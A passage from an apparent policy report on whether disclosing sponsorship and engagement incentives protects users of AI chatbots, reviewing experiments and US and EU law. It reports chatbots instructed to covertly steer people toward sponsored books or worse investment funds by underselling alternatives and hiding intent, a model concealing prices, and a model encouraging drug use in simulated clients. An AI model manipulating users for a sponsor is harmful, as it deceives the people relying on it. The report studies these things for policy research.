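| Avoiding the conflict | Advice becomes less biased | The adviser can refuse the conflict, and recipients notice if nothing is disclosed |
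| Reminder of norms | Advice becomes less biased under "clients first" and more biased under "self-interests first" | The adviser recognises a norm for the situation |

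## What disclosure does when the adviser is an AI

In the experiments with human advisers, disclosure backfired largely because advisers felt freer to exaggerate once they had given a warning, and recipients felt awkward about refusing the advice. These feelings matter less or not at all when the adviser is a chatbot, so disclosure should work differently.

### Which mechanisms should carry over

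The pressure to follow distrusted advice should weaken most. A woman who rejects the vacuum cleaner a chatbot recommends disappoints nobody in the conversation, and whoever loses the commission doesn't see her refuse. She is also unlikely to fear that the chatbot will take her refusal as an accusation. Some pressure may remain, since people who say goodbye to a companion chatbot before closing the app are evidently being polite to it. But it should rarely be strong enough to make disclosure increase compliance, as disclosure did in the lottery experiments.

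When an AI's incentives are disclosed, recipients will probably still discount its advice too little. Someone who learns that a shop profits from a recommendation has to guess how far the profit has shifted the advice, whether a clerk or a chatbot gave it. The problem could be worse with an AI, because a customer may accept that a bank earns a commission but see nobody in the conversation who could be tempted to lie to earn it.

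A human adviser who discloses a conflict of interest may exaggerate his advice because he expects people to give it less weight. A language model will do so only if its instructions or training lead it to, but a provider could cause this by accident. If a shop labels its sponsored products, tests several versions of its assistant and keeps the one that sells the most, it will tend to keep a version that promotes those products strongly enough to offset the effect of the labels.

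Moral licensing requires someone who would otherwise feel guilty, and with an AI adviser that person works for the provider or the shop. For example, a manager might approve a pushier system prompt because every sponsored product now carries a label. Similarly, the provider, not the chatbot, can turn down a commission to avoid disclosing it. Both effects would appear in company decisions, so they won't show up in an experiment where researchers write the chatbot's instructions.

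Disclosure might still raise trust. Readers sometimes take a payment to a blogger as a sign of the blogger's expertise. A payment for a place in a chatbot's answer is no evidence of the chatbot's knowledge, but a shopper could assume that companies pay to promote only their best products.

If these predictions are right, disclosure should seldom backfire with an AI adviser, but it should not do much good either.

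### Choosing a book

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books each person saw as sponsored, so sponsored books were no better or worse on average than the rest.

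Some participants used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. The others talked to a chatbot running on a recent model from OpenAI (GPT-5.2), Google (Gemini 3 Pro), Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.5), Alibaba (Qwen3 235b) or DeepSeek (v3.2). Each time the chatbot searched the catalogue, it showed five books, one of them sponsored. In one group, it put the sponsored book first but used the catalogue's descriptions. In another, it had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored book and never to mention the sponsorship.

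The disclosure group's chatbot had the same persuasive aim. These participants read a warning that it would promote some products, and each sponsored book carried a "Sponsored" label. In the last group, the chatbot had to persuade people without their noticing.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
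| Chatbot, sponsored book first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Persuading chatbot that hid its intent | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

People who noticed bias pointed out the books they thought the system had favoured. The detection score is the average share of those books that really were sponsored, with a zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

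Choosing at random would give a sponsored book 20% of the time. Compared with that baseline, placing sponsored books first made little difference, on the search page or in the chat, while persuasion more than doubled the share of sponsored books chosen. The five models did not differ significantly.

Salvi and colleagues report that the warning and labels did not significantly reduce persuasion. The estimated reduction was 5.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.5. The p-value was 0.47 after correction for all ten pairwise comparisons between groups, and 0.10 without it. The uncorrected 95% interval runs from a reduction of about 12.5 points to an increase of about 1.1, so a modest benefit is quite possible. The researchers recruited enough people to detect a difference of roughly 10 points and could easily have missed a smaller one.

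The chatbot's persuasion had raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 34.4 percentage points. Disclosure removed about 17% of that increase, with an interval ranging from no reduction to more than a third. The strongest warning about ChatGPT's political bias cut persuasion by 28%, which is within this range.

The comparison is also uncertain because the group without disclosure took part in January 2026 and the group with disclosure took part two weeks later, in a separate study. Differences between the two sets of recruits could have hidden or exaggerated an effect of this size. The researchers tested the warning and the labels only together, so their effects can't be separated. The warning might have made people more careful while the labels made some books look endorsed, or one of the two might have had no effect.

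### Why the labels did so little

Only 39.9% of people in the disclosure group said they had noticed any bias, although the group had read a warning and could see the labels. The other 60% may still have noticed the labels, because the question was about bias in the recommendations, and someone could know which books were sponsored but think the chatbot had described all of them fairly. Salvi and colleagues similarly suggest that people registered the label without connecting it to what the chatbot was telling them.

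People who missed the bias mostly did so because they never became suspicious. Those who did notice bias could usually tell which books it favored. Of the books they pointed out, 80% were sponsored when the chatbot persuaded without disclosure and 87% when it disclosed.

The chatbots' methods may explain why suspicion was rare. Salvi and colleagues had three language models code the descriptions in all 1,207 persuasive conversations for eleven tactics, after checking the coding against human judgements. The chatbots used superlatives and emotional language far more for sponsored books, but the tactics most closely associated with a sponsored choice were attaching caveats to the other books and describing them in flat, unappealing terms. The researchers did not control which tactics a chatbot used, so these associations may not be causal. If they are, a label on the sponsored book misses much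 of the problem, because it does not disclose that the chatbot is underselling the alternatives.

Disclosure hardly changed the chatbots' tactics. In a statistical breakdown, differences in tactics explained about 0.6 points of the gap between the groups with and without disclosure (interval −4.4 to 5.6). So, unlike the human advisers, the models did not exaggerate more to make up for the labels. This is a weak test of strategic exaggeration, though, because the chatbots were already pushing hard and their instructions didn't ask them to overcome the labels. The one new tactic was occasionally presenting sponsorship as a sign of a book's quality, a conclusion that people advised by humans sometimes draw on their own.

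The warning and labels reduced the chatbots' influence by 17%, while having to hide their intent reduced it by about 60%, mainly because the chatbots toned down their tactics. Their descriptions of sponsored books were 29 words longer than those of other books, compared with 67 words longer for chatbots that persuaded openly. But people were even less likely to notice the hidden persuasion, and it still raised the share of sponsored choices by 13.8 percentage points over neutral descriptions.

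### Learning the truth afterwards

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. The researchers then explained the purpose of the experiment, identified the sponsored books and let everyone decide again.

After the debriefing, the share of people keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three groups with a persuading chatbot, including 5.0 points in the disclosure group, where people had known from the start that the chatbot was promoting some books. Salvi and colleagues conclude that people learned something from the debriefing that they had not learned from the labels. That is plausible, but people may also have been reacting to the word "manipulation" or to a researcher's apparent disapproval. The share also fell by 3.2 points among people whose chatbot had used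 neutral descriptions and had not tried to persuade them.

Most people stood by their choice. In the disclosure group, about 155 people had kept their book at first, and 23 of them gave it up after the debriefing. Those who still kept it may have been right to, since the sponsored books were as good as the others on average. That also means the experiment can't show whether disclosure left people better off, only whether it changed their choices.

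### Two funds, one of them worse

Greubel and colleagues could measure harm because one option in their experiment was always worse. In each of six periods, participants acting as investors received 100 units of experimental money and decided how much to put into an index fund. They then chose between two companies whose funds tracked the same index. Company A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while company B charged 6 units and 3%.

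An investor who puts in x units each period ends up with 0.91(x − 2)G from company A or 0.97(x − 6)G from company B, where G depends only on how the index performs. Whatever the market does, A is better when x is 66 or less, and B is better when x is 67 or more. At 45 units, for example, the investor gets 39.1G from A and 37.8G from B. The better company is hard to identify from the fees alone, and more than a third of investors without advice chose the worse one.

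Other investors could ask a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, which had instructions to steer them subtly towards one of the two companies, picked at random. When the researchers simply asked the model for the right answer, it gave it in 99% of trials, so bad advice in the experiment came from the instructions and not from a lack of ability. The researchers presented the chatbot to half of these investors as a neutral AI adviser. They presented it to the other half as belonging to the investor's bank, and these investors knew that the bank stood to gain. Two further groups took advice from people who earned £2.50 if the investor chose a particular company.

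| Adviser | Investors | Chose the better company when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better company when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 600 | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 600 | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Paid lay person, interest disclosed | 600 | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Paid financial adviser, interest disclosed | 200 | 82.2% | 38.4% |

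Of the 300 investors without advice, 63.7% chose the better company. The neutral chatbot raised that share by 23.6 points or lowered it by 29.3 points, depending on which company it promoted. Chatbot advice could also mislead people who would have chosen well alone. Among investors for whom B was the right choice, 87.7% of those without advice picked it, compared with 47.9% of those to whom the bank's chatbot promoted A.

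Disclosing the bank's interest made no significant difference. When the chatbot promoted the worse company, investors who knew of that interest chose the better one 0.8 percentage points more often than those who didn't, with a 95% interval of roughly −7 to +9. Both groups rated the advice's influence on them at 3.39 on a five-point scale. When the chatbot promoted the better company, investors who knew of the bank's interest followed the advice slightly more often, so there is no sign that disclosure made them reject good advice.

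However, the chatbot that disclosed an interest was also presented as a bank's, while the other was anonymous. People may think that a bank's chatbot knows more about funds, which could have offset any loss of trust caused by the disclosure. A group given a bank's chatbot with no disclosure would have separated the two effects.

### What the investors knew

The disclosure was a sentence in the instructions, which investors read before making any decisions: the participant playing the bank "receives a bonus payment, the size of which depends on your choice". It left out how large the bonus was and which company would trigger it, and the chatbot was not instructed to mention the bonus. Investors had to pass a short comprehension test, but it covered only how often they would decide and how much money they had. Some investors may have missed the disclosure or forgotten it by the time they used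 the chatbot.

People who remembered the disclosure did not know which way to correct for the bias. The general warning about bias in ChatGPT also didn't tell people which way to correct, and it had no detectable effect. The labels on the books identified the promoted product, and their estimated benefit was larger, but both estimates are too imprecise to show that identifying the product made the difference.

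Investors weren't told which choice would help the person playing the bank, so they couldn't follow the advice as a favour. This design rules out the panhandler effect as an explanation for the result, but it can't show whether the effect would occur with a chatbot.

The stakes were also very low. With average returns, choosing the wrong company cost an investor who put in 45 units less than 4 pence, and one who put in all 100 less than 6 pence. People therefore had little reason to check the fees, and a disclosure might have made them more careful if their own savings had been at stake.

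Ignoring a biased adviser doesn't always improve decisions, even when the adviser deserves no trust. In this experiment, ignoring the neutral chatbot would have raised the share of good choices by 29.3 points when it was wrong and lowered it by 23.6 points when it was right. On these figures, ignoring it helps only if the promoted company is the better one less than about 55% of the time. The chatbot promoted each company equally often by design, so a perfectly effective disclosure would have raised the share of good choices by only about 3 points overall. Disclosure would help more if a real sponsor paid for promotion because its product was hard to sell on merit, since the chatbot would then be wrong more often.

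### Compared with paid human advisers

The bank's chatbot influenced investors more than lay advisers with the same disclosed incentive did. It raised good choices by 9.9 points more than they did when promoting the better company, and lowered them by 13.6 points more when promoting the worse one. Professional advisers' influence was closer to the chatbot's, but that comparison involved only 200 investors, and Greubel and colleagues treat it as exploratory.

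The difference may arise because people discount a conflict of interest less when it belongs to an AI's provider than when it belongs to a person, or because the chatbots argued better. Greubel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each adviser's messages were, without telling it which came from an AI. On a nine-point scale, the chatbots averaged 6.22 and the humans 4.73. The chatbots' success rate was 12.2 percentage points higher than the humans'. Controlling for the ratings cut this gap to 2.2 points, or to 6.3 when the researchers also controlled for features of the language. GPT-5 mini had written the chatbots' advice, which could have biased its ratings, but Claude Haiku 4.5 gave similar results.

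Neither explanation shows whether disclosure works differently for humans and AI. Every human adviser in the experiment had a disclosed interest, so the effect of disclosing it is unknown. To make the comparison, researchers would need four groups: a human and a chatbot, each with and without disclosure.

### Labelled advertisements inside answers

In both experiments, disclosure was part of a task built around a single purchase. *Ads that Talk Back* tested it in a more ordinary setting. 179 people used a chatbot for everyday online tasks without knowing that the study was about advertising. Some used a normal chatbot, some used one that inserted advertisements into its answers, and some used one that also labelled them. When asked for a diet and exercise plan, for example, a chatbot with advertisements might recommend a particular calorie-counting app.

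Of the people shown labelled advertisements, 49.15% did not notice any, which matches 29 of 59 people. With a sample this small, the true share could be anywhere from about 36% to 62%. Very few interacted with the disclosure. Many participants noticed that the chatbot mentioned products but did not think of this as advertising.

When the advertisements weren't labelled, people found the answers containing them more credible and helpful than the normal ones. Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, add that the advertisements made the chatbot 3% to 4% worse at many tasks. With labels, people rated the chatbot as less trustworthy and more intrusive. Since about half of them noticed no advertisements, much of this change may have come from the other half.

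Disclosure thus lowered people's opinion of the chatbot, but that doesn't show that it protected them, because how much people trust an adviser often doesn't match how much it influences them. Tang and Shin report that many participants said the chatbot had affected their decisions, and some said they had "outsourced" their decisions to it, but these are self-reports. The study provides better evidence about the provider's incentives. A company may lose trust by labeling such advertisements honestly and gain some by hiding them, at least until users find out. Once participants knew what the chatbot had been doing, they called the practice deceptive and predatory.

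In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested where people prefer to see an advertisement in a chatbot conversation. They inserted the same advertisement into 258 conversations before the chatbot's answer, early in it, late in it or after it, with and without a "Sponsored" marker. Participants compared two positions at a time on six questions, such as which version read more smoothly and which they preferred overall, giving 18,576 judgements. Participants generally liked an advertisement less where it was easier to notice. Adding the marker shifted their preference towards the end of the answer.

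This suggests that a provider guided by users' preferences would put labelled advertisements below its answers, as OpenAI does in ChatGPT. That separates the advertisements from the advice, but it may also mean fewer people see the labels. Each comparison was between two positions with the same labelling, so the results don't show whether people like labels. They also don't show whether a label changes what people buy.

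### Noticing a hidden objective without help

Disclosure would matter less if people could detect a hidden interest on their own. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this indirectly with 233 people in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. Each person considered three imaginary situations, either financial, such as choosing a product, or emotional, such as handling a conflict. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants then discussed the situation with a neutral chatbot, one with a hidden aim of steering them to a harmful option, or one with the same hidden aim and a list of psychological tactics.

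In the financial situations, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the first manipulative chatbot and 59.6% with the second. With the neutral chatbot, they switched in 28.3% of cases according to the detailed results, but 35.8% according to the abstract. In the emotional situations, they switched in about 42% of cases with either manipulative chatbot and 12.8% with the neutral one.

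The list of tactics therefore did not make the chatbot more effective, but it may have made the chatbot's ulterior motives easier to spot. The researchers asked for general feedback without mentioning such motives. In the financial situations, 13.2% of people suggested the chatbot might have them after using the version without the list, and 28.9% did after using the version with it. Nobody did with the neutral chatbot. In the emotional situations, no more than about 10% of any group raised the possibility, and the differences were not significant.

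More people might have voiced a suspicion if the researchers had asked; when Salvi and colleagues asked, 22.3% reported bias. Even so, both experiments suggest that most people miss a hidden objective in a single conversation, and that heavy-handed tactics reveal it more often than subtle ones. Sabour and colleagues did not test disclosure, so their results show how much it could help but not whether it would.

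### Failing to correct is not the same as backfiring

A disclosure can have no effect, leaving people as exposed as before, or it can backfire and leave them worse off. The books and funds experiments allow a rough comparison of these outcomes because both experiments show how people chose without persuasion.

| | Chose a sponsored book | Chose the worse fund company |
|---|---|---|
| No persuasion | 26.8% | 36.3% |
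| Persuasion without disclosure | 61.2% | 65.6% |
| Persuasion with disclosure | 55.5% | 64.8% |
| Share of the chatbot's influence that disclosure removed | 17% | 3% |
| Approximate 95% interval for that share | −3% to 36% | −24% to 29% |

In the right-hand column, "no persuasion" means investors received no advice, and the other rows cover investors whose chatbot promoted the worse company. The intervals don't include uncertainty about the chatbot's influence, so the real uncertainty is slightly greater. A negative share would mean a backfire.

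Both results rule out anything close to a full correction, but they are compatible with no effect and with a benefit of up to about a third. Neither is evidence that disclosure backfires. The books experiment comes close to excluding a backfire, but the funds experiment doesn't, because its interval includes an increase of about 7 points in bad choices.

These studies therefore do not show that disclosure backfires with AI. The human experiments are not a reliable guide to what will happen either, because the conditions that produced their clearest backfires were largely absent from the AI studies. The next table compares the predictions with the results.

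| Mechanism | Prediction for an AI adviser | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | Still too small | Supported in both experiments, though a modest discount is possible |
| Panhandler effect and insinuation anxiety | Much weaker | Disclosure did not increase compliance, but nobody measured the feelings, and the funds experiment ruled out the panhandler effect by design |
| Strategic exaggeration | Only if instructions, training or selection encourage it | Labels did not change the models' tactics, but nobody selected models for sales |
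| Moral licensing | Only among staff at the provider or shop | Untested |
| Payment as a good sign | Possible | Some models presented sponsorship as a mark of quality, with unknown effects on shoppers |
| Avoiding the conflict | Only the provider can do it | Untested |

The prediction about discounting has the most support. The results also fit the prediction about social pressure, but they would look the same if pressure and discounting were both present and cancelled each other out. That seems unlikely with an unfamiliar shopping assistant, but more plausible with a companion chatbot that a user has talked to every night for a year.

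### Disclosures that nobody has tried

None of these experiments told people both which product a payment favoured and how large the payment was. A message such as "we earn £40 if you buy A and nothing if you buy B" is more specific than a label or a general warning, so it could be more effective, but people might again fail to discount the advice. The experiments also didn't compare an on-screen notice with the chatbot itself disclosing its provider's interest mid-conversation. With human advisers, who disclosed the conflict made a large difference.

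Each experiment also covered only a single session. People who use an assistant for months might learn how far to trust its sponsored suggestions, or they might stop noticing the labels. The researchers also fixed the chatbots' instructions in advance, whereas a company can keep adjusting an assistant until its labelled products sell as well as they did without labels. An experiment could imitate this by training a model with a reward for sales, then adding labels and continuing the training to see whether the labels lose their effect.

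The largest gap is that no experiment here disclosed that a provider had tuned or selected a model to bring users back. People would find such a disclosure harder to use than a "Sponsored" label, which points to one product. Tuning for engagement can affect every answer, and a user can't tell whether a reply is reassuring because it is true or because reassuring replies scored well for engagement. Users might sensibly respond by asking somebody else or ending the conversation sooner, rather than by discounting a particular recommendation.

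The closest evidence is mixed. Warning people that a chatbot flatters them did not reduce its influence, but the warning did not say what the company gained from the flattery. In another experiment, telling people that a chatbot was trying to persuade them made it less persuasive. To find out which result applies to disclosing a provider's incentives, researchers could test two versions of an assistant, one of them selected because it brought users back more often, and tell half of each version's users how the provider chose it. They would then measure whether the users who were told followed bad advice less often while still following good advice. Including the version not selected this way would show whether the disclosure helps people recognise a problem or just makes them distrust any assistant.

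## Rules and designs that remove or limit the conflict

In the experiments with books and investment funds, disclosure removed at most about a third of a chatbot's influence. Providers and regulators have three other options, each requiring work from different people. They can keep advertising out of the answers, forbid the payment or training target that creates the conflict, or let outsiders check what the provider does.

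| Remedy | What the user must do | What the provider must do | What the regulator must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose the conflict | Notice the disclosure and discount the advice by the right amount | State who pays and for what | Check that disclosures appear and are clear |
| Separate advertising from answers | Tell an advertisement from an answer | Keep advertisers' money and wishes out of the answers | Look behind the screen to see whether the separation is real |
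| Forbid or remove the conflict | Nothing | Give up the payment, or stop training and selecting models for it | Define the conflict and find breaches |
| Independent checking | Nothing | Open its records and systems | Decide who may audit, what they see and who pays them |

### How a provider could comply in form

Disclosure tells the user that somebody gains from the advice. Sah (2023) objects in *The paradox of disclosure* that it relies on the recipient to use that information competently. She and her colleagues tested a careful version with about 1,900 patients at the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital. Before their appointments, some patients whose doctors had financial ties to industry worth $20,000 or more received a letter disclosing those ties. The letter came from the hospital, so it put little social pressure on them, and 57% of patients knew about the ties afterwards. But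 it made no significant difference to their trust or to how many missed or cancelled appointments.

Sah concludes that disclosure needs to come with an easy way to switch to an adviser without the conflict. Disclosure might therefore achieve more with chatbots, since users can open a rival in seconds, than with doctors, whom ill people can't readily change. This requires that a rival without the conflict exists and that users can identify it. A provider could still technically comply with a disclosure rule by labelling every sponsored product while its assistant describes the alternatives in flat, unappealing terms, as the chatbots did in the book experiment.

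Separating advertising from answers is meant to stop payments from changing the answers, but advertising can still influence which version of an assistant a provider releases. Suppose a provider tests two versions, both of which keep advertisers out of the answers. Version B more often ends by offering to compare a few more products. Its users shop for longer and see 5% more advertisements, so the provider releases B. Advertising has then shaped the advice, even though the model has never seen an advertisement. To prevent this, the provider would also have to keep revenue figures away from the people who choose between versions.

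Removing the conflict addresses the incentive itself and requires no action from users, but it is the hardest remedy to define. If a rule forbids rewarding a model for the time users spend with it, a provider can instead reward the number of messages, or a satisfaction score that rises with both time and messages.

Independent checking addresses secrecy but does not itself remove a conflict. Without it, the public has to take the provider's word that it has separated or removed anything. A provider could technically comply by letting auditors test the released model but not see the versions it rejected. Auditors can have conflicts too. Sah gives the example of credit rating agencies, which depended on the firms that hired them to evaluate mortgage-backed securities.

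### American law

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive commercial practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, calls a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice, whether by stating a falsehood or leaving out a fact. Wu and colleagues note that this definition covers advertisements that look like objective rankings but order products by what sellers pay. In 2020 the FTC finalised a settlement in such a case with LendEDU, a website that compared student loans. A chatbot that secretly favours vacuum cleaner A for money does much the same thing.

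Wu and colleagues connect other behaviour in their tests to the same law. The FTC has warned companies about hiding information from consumers, and one model, Qwen 3 Next, concealed prices in about a quarter of the cases where a comparison would have hurt the sponsor. The FTC has also condemned repeated prompts that wear people down until they agree.

The FTC's Endorsement Guides explain how Section 5 applies to recommendations. An endorser needs to clearly disclose a connection to the seller if people would not expect the connection and it could affect how much weight they give the recommendation. A chatbot may or may not count as an endorser, but Section 5 would apply to a hidden payment either way. The disclosure test is harder to apply to a shop's own assistant, because customers may expect it to favour the shop's goods.

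A clear label usually satisfies these rules, which don't forbid the payment itself. The ban on unfair practices could go further, because it doesn't require anyone to have been misled. The FTC must show that a practice causes substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid it and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. Training a model to maximise return visits might meet that test if the model encouraged drug use in a few vulnerable people, as one did in the experiment with simulated therapy clients. It would be much harder to prove that millions of people had received slightly worse advice, although the FTC counts a small harm to many people as substantial.

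Much of the FTC's early enforcement against AI companies concerned their claims about their products. DoNotPay, for example, had advertised a "robot lawyer", and the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. In September 2025 the FTC asked about incentives more directly, ordering seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain among other things how they make money from users' engagement with companion chatbots. It used its power to conduct studies, which lets it collect such information but not impose remedies.

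### European law

The EU's main consumer law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, applies to any trader that targets consumers in the EU, even from outside it. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal to replace the directive, calls it a "general safety net". The directive treats hiding the commercial purpose of a message as misleading. Its list of practices that are always unfair includes showing search results without disclosing that a seller paid for a place or a higher rank. A chatbot that searches for vacuum cleaners and recommends one whose maker paid comes close to doing this.

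The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to mark each advertisement, name the advertiser and whoever paid for it, and give the main reasons why the user is seeing it. But the law defines an online platform as a service that spreads users' content to the public, and a private conversation with a chatbot doesn't obviously fit that definition.

Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies whether distortion is the system's objective or only its effect, so it could cover a model that became manipulative through training. But the technique must seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Paying £40 too much for a vacuum cleaner would presumably not count as significant harm. The Act also contains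 transparency duties, which Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) lists among the main developments of the third quarter of 2026. One of these duties is to tell people that they are talking to an AI, but this doesn't reveal who profits from its advice.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's proposal for a Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November 2026, is not yet law, and Parliament and the member states' governments can still change it. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 would forbid any trader to design or run an online interface in a way likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers". A similar rule in the Digital Services Act covers only platforms, and it is unclear whether a chatbot's provider counts as a platform. Article 10 would apply to the provider either way. The Commission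 could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for the most widespread breaches.

A clause in the proposal's definitions may matter more for engagement. Consumer law generally protects people's "transactional decisions", such as whether to buy something. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) notes that the proposal counts continuing to use a service as one of these decisions, which confirms an existing interpretation of the directive. A companion app that makes a user feel guilty for saying goodbye would then be influencing a protected decision even if she never spends money. The proposal also recognises that someone's circumstances can make her vulnerable, whatever her age or health. That could help people like the user who needed money for rent and heard about payday lenders.

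None of this bans rewarding a model when users return. To challenge the practice, a regulator would have to show that the resulting conversations manipulate people, and a court would have to accept that a model's answers are part of the "interface". Sibony and colleagues also describe a rule against conduct that undermines compliance with the new digital provisions. It might apply to an assistant that talked users out of a protection, however it learned to do so.

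The proposal would also let users turn off addictive features, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act*. This again relies on users to act. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposal as a whole leaves too much responsibility with users. She works for European Digital Rights, which campaigned for stronger protections. Ströbele Romero (2026) likewise warns in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* that one of the rules could end up like cookie banners, which people click away without reading.

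The articles on AI agents come closest to addressing the problem of a hidden sponsor. Dolejš's *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* says they cover software that can make decisions with legal effect, such as concluding a contract, without human intervention. On first use, the consumer would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, only certain kinds or none. The company offering the agent would also have to provide information, a requirement meant to stop agents from becoming "double agents" that secretly serve someone else.

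These rules still cover an agent even if its user approves each purchase, but they seem not to cover an assistant that only recommends a vacuum cleaner and leaves the user to buy it. The risk to the user is similar, since a person who trusts the recommendation may buy the same machine. The remedy against double agents is itself a form of disclosure.

| Rule | Does it reach a hidden or unlabelled advertisement? | Does it reach a training objective? |
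|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, deception | Yes | Only if the company misleads people about it |
| FTC Act, unfairness | Possibly | Possibly, with proof of substantial injury |
| FTC Endorsement Guides | Yes, if people wouldn't expect the payment | No |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Yes | Only through its effect on consumers' decisions |
| Digital Services Act, advertising rule | Yes, on online platforms | No |
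| AI Act, Article 5 | Only if it is manipulative and significantly harmful | Only if it produces manipulation that is significantly harmful |
| Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | Yes | Only through its effects, which explicitly include continued use |

### The SEC's attempt to require removal

An American proposal would have reached training objectives directly, though only in finance. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates brokers and investment advisers, proposed rules for technology that predicts or guides investors' behaviour. The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023) would have required firms to take three steps:

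1. Test the technology to see whether it takes any interest of the firm into account.
2. Decide whether this puts the firm's interest ahead of investors' interests.
3. If so, eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect.

The SEC argued that disclosure would not be enough, because these systems are complex and opaque and can quickly spread a firm's bias to a very large number of investors.

Suppose a broker's program ranks funds by how well they fit the customer, plus w times the revenue they bring the firm. Fund X scores 80 for fit and brings in $10. Fund Y scores 78 and brings in $30. If w is 0.2, X gets 82 and Y gets 84, so the program recommends Y, even though X suits the customer better. Setting w to zero would eliminate the conflict and put X first. The firm might instead neutralise the conflict's effect by using revenue only to break ties between funds that fit equally well.

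No single number in a neural network shows how much weight it gives the firm's interests. The SEC therefore suggested A/B tests that compare a system's behaviour with and without the factors that favour the firm. It also wanted firms to look for proxies, such as a reward for frequent trading when the firm earns more with each trade. If a network's training data included the firm's profits, the firm would have had to examine their effect, however small their weight. Because a model's behaviour can drift, some firms might have needed to repeat the tests even if they hadn't changed the system.

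The rules would have covered chatbots that answer complex investment questions but not those that only give opening hours or an account balance. They would not have covered a general-purpose assistant whose provider was neither a broker nor an investment adviser, even if millions of people asked it where to put their savings.

The SEC cited a case it had settled with Charles Schwab in 2022 over automated investment portfolios that the company advertised as having no fee. According to the SEC, Schwab had set in advance how much of each portfolio to hold in cash, because an affiliate earned a guaranteed amount of revenue at those levels. Too much cash can reduce returns when markets rise. The SEC charged Schwab with failing to disclose this conflict to customers, who paid nothing for the advice. Under the proposed rules, Schwab would also have had to check whether the arrangement put its own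 interest first and, if so, correct it.

### Objections and withdrawal

The five commissioners voted 3–2 to propose the rules, as InsuranceNewsNet's *SEC rule on data analytics praised by consumer groups, ripped by industry* reports. Hester Peirce, one of the two who voted against, set out her reasons in a dissent. Peirce (2023), in *Through the Looking Glass*, makes four main objections:

- Investors can think for themselves, so the SEC should not give up on disclosure.
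- The definition of the technology is so broad that it includes spreadsheets.
- Brokers and advisers already have duties to deal with conflicts.
- Small firms could not afford the testing and would abandon useful tools.

The point about breadth is strong, since the SEC itself asked whether to exempt a system trained on all the books in the English language. Peirce also asks how a firm could be confident that it had found one conflicted factor among thousands, a fair question about any large model.

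Her argument about existing duties is weaker. According to the SEC, an investment adviser's duty of loyalty requires it to eliminate its conflicts or disclose them fully and fairly. The proposal would have ruled out disclosure as an option when the technology put the firm's interests first, so it did more than repeat existing duties. Whether that was wise depends on how well disclosure works. The chatbot experiments give little support to Peirce's confidence in disclosure, although none tested a detailed disclosure to someone with a lot of money at stake.

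Peirce also asks, "Aren't humans even more complex?" They are, but a firm can test a model in a way nobody can test a broker, by running it with and without a commission in its instructions and comparing thousands of answers. This makes a rule requiring firms to remove the conflict more practical for AI than for people, at least where the firm controls the model.

The industry also opposed the rules. The Insured Retirement Institute, a trade association, said they could discourage innovation, according to 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*. The SEC withdrew them on 12 June 2025, after a change of administration. Its *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025) states that the SEC does not intend to issue final rules and that any future action would need a new proposal. According to Proskauer's *SEC Withdraws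 Fourteen Rule Proposals*, the SEC withdrew thirteen other proposals at the same time, and most observers had already doubted that the new commissioners would adopt them.

The episode shows that requiring firms to remove conflicts is politically harder than requiring them to disclose conflicts, even in an industry with strict rules on the subject. Since no firm ever had to comply, it doesn't show whether removal would have improved the advice or driven small firms away from useful tools.

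### A duty of loyalty

The SEC tried to regulate particular technologies. Some legal scholars would instead regulate the relationship between a company and its users. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, argued in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that some online companies should owe their users duties like those of a doctor or lawyer. Lawyers call someone with such duties a fiduciary. Applied to AI assistants, the argument runs as follows:

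1. People are easy to exploit when they depend on an expert whose work they can't check and to whom they give private information.
2. For this reason, the law requires doctors, lawyers and certain other professionals to be loyal to the people they serve.
3. Users depend on the provider of an AI assistant in the same way.
4. The provider should therefore owe its users a duty of loyalty.

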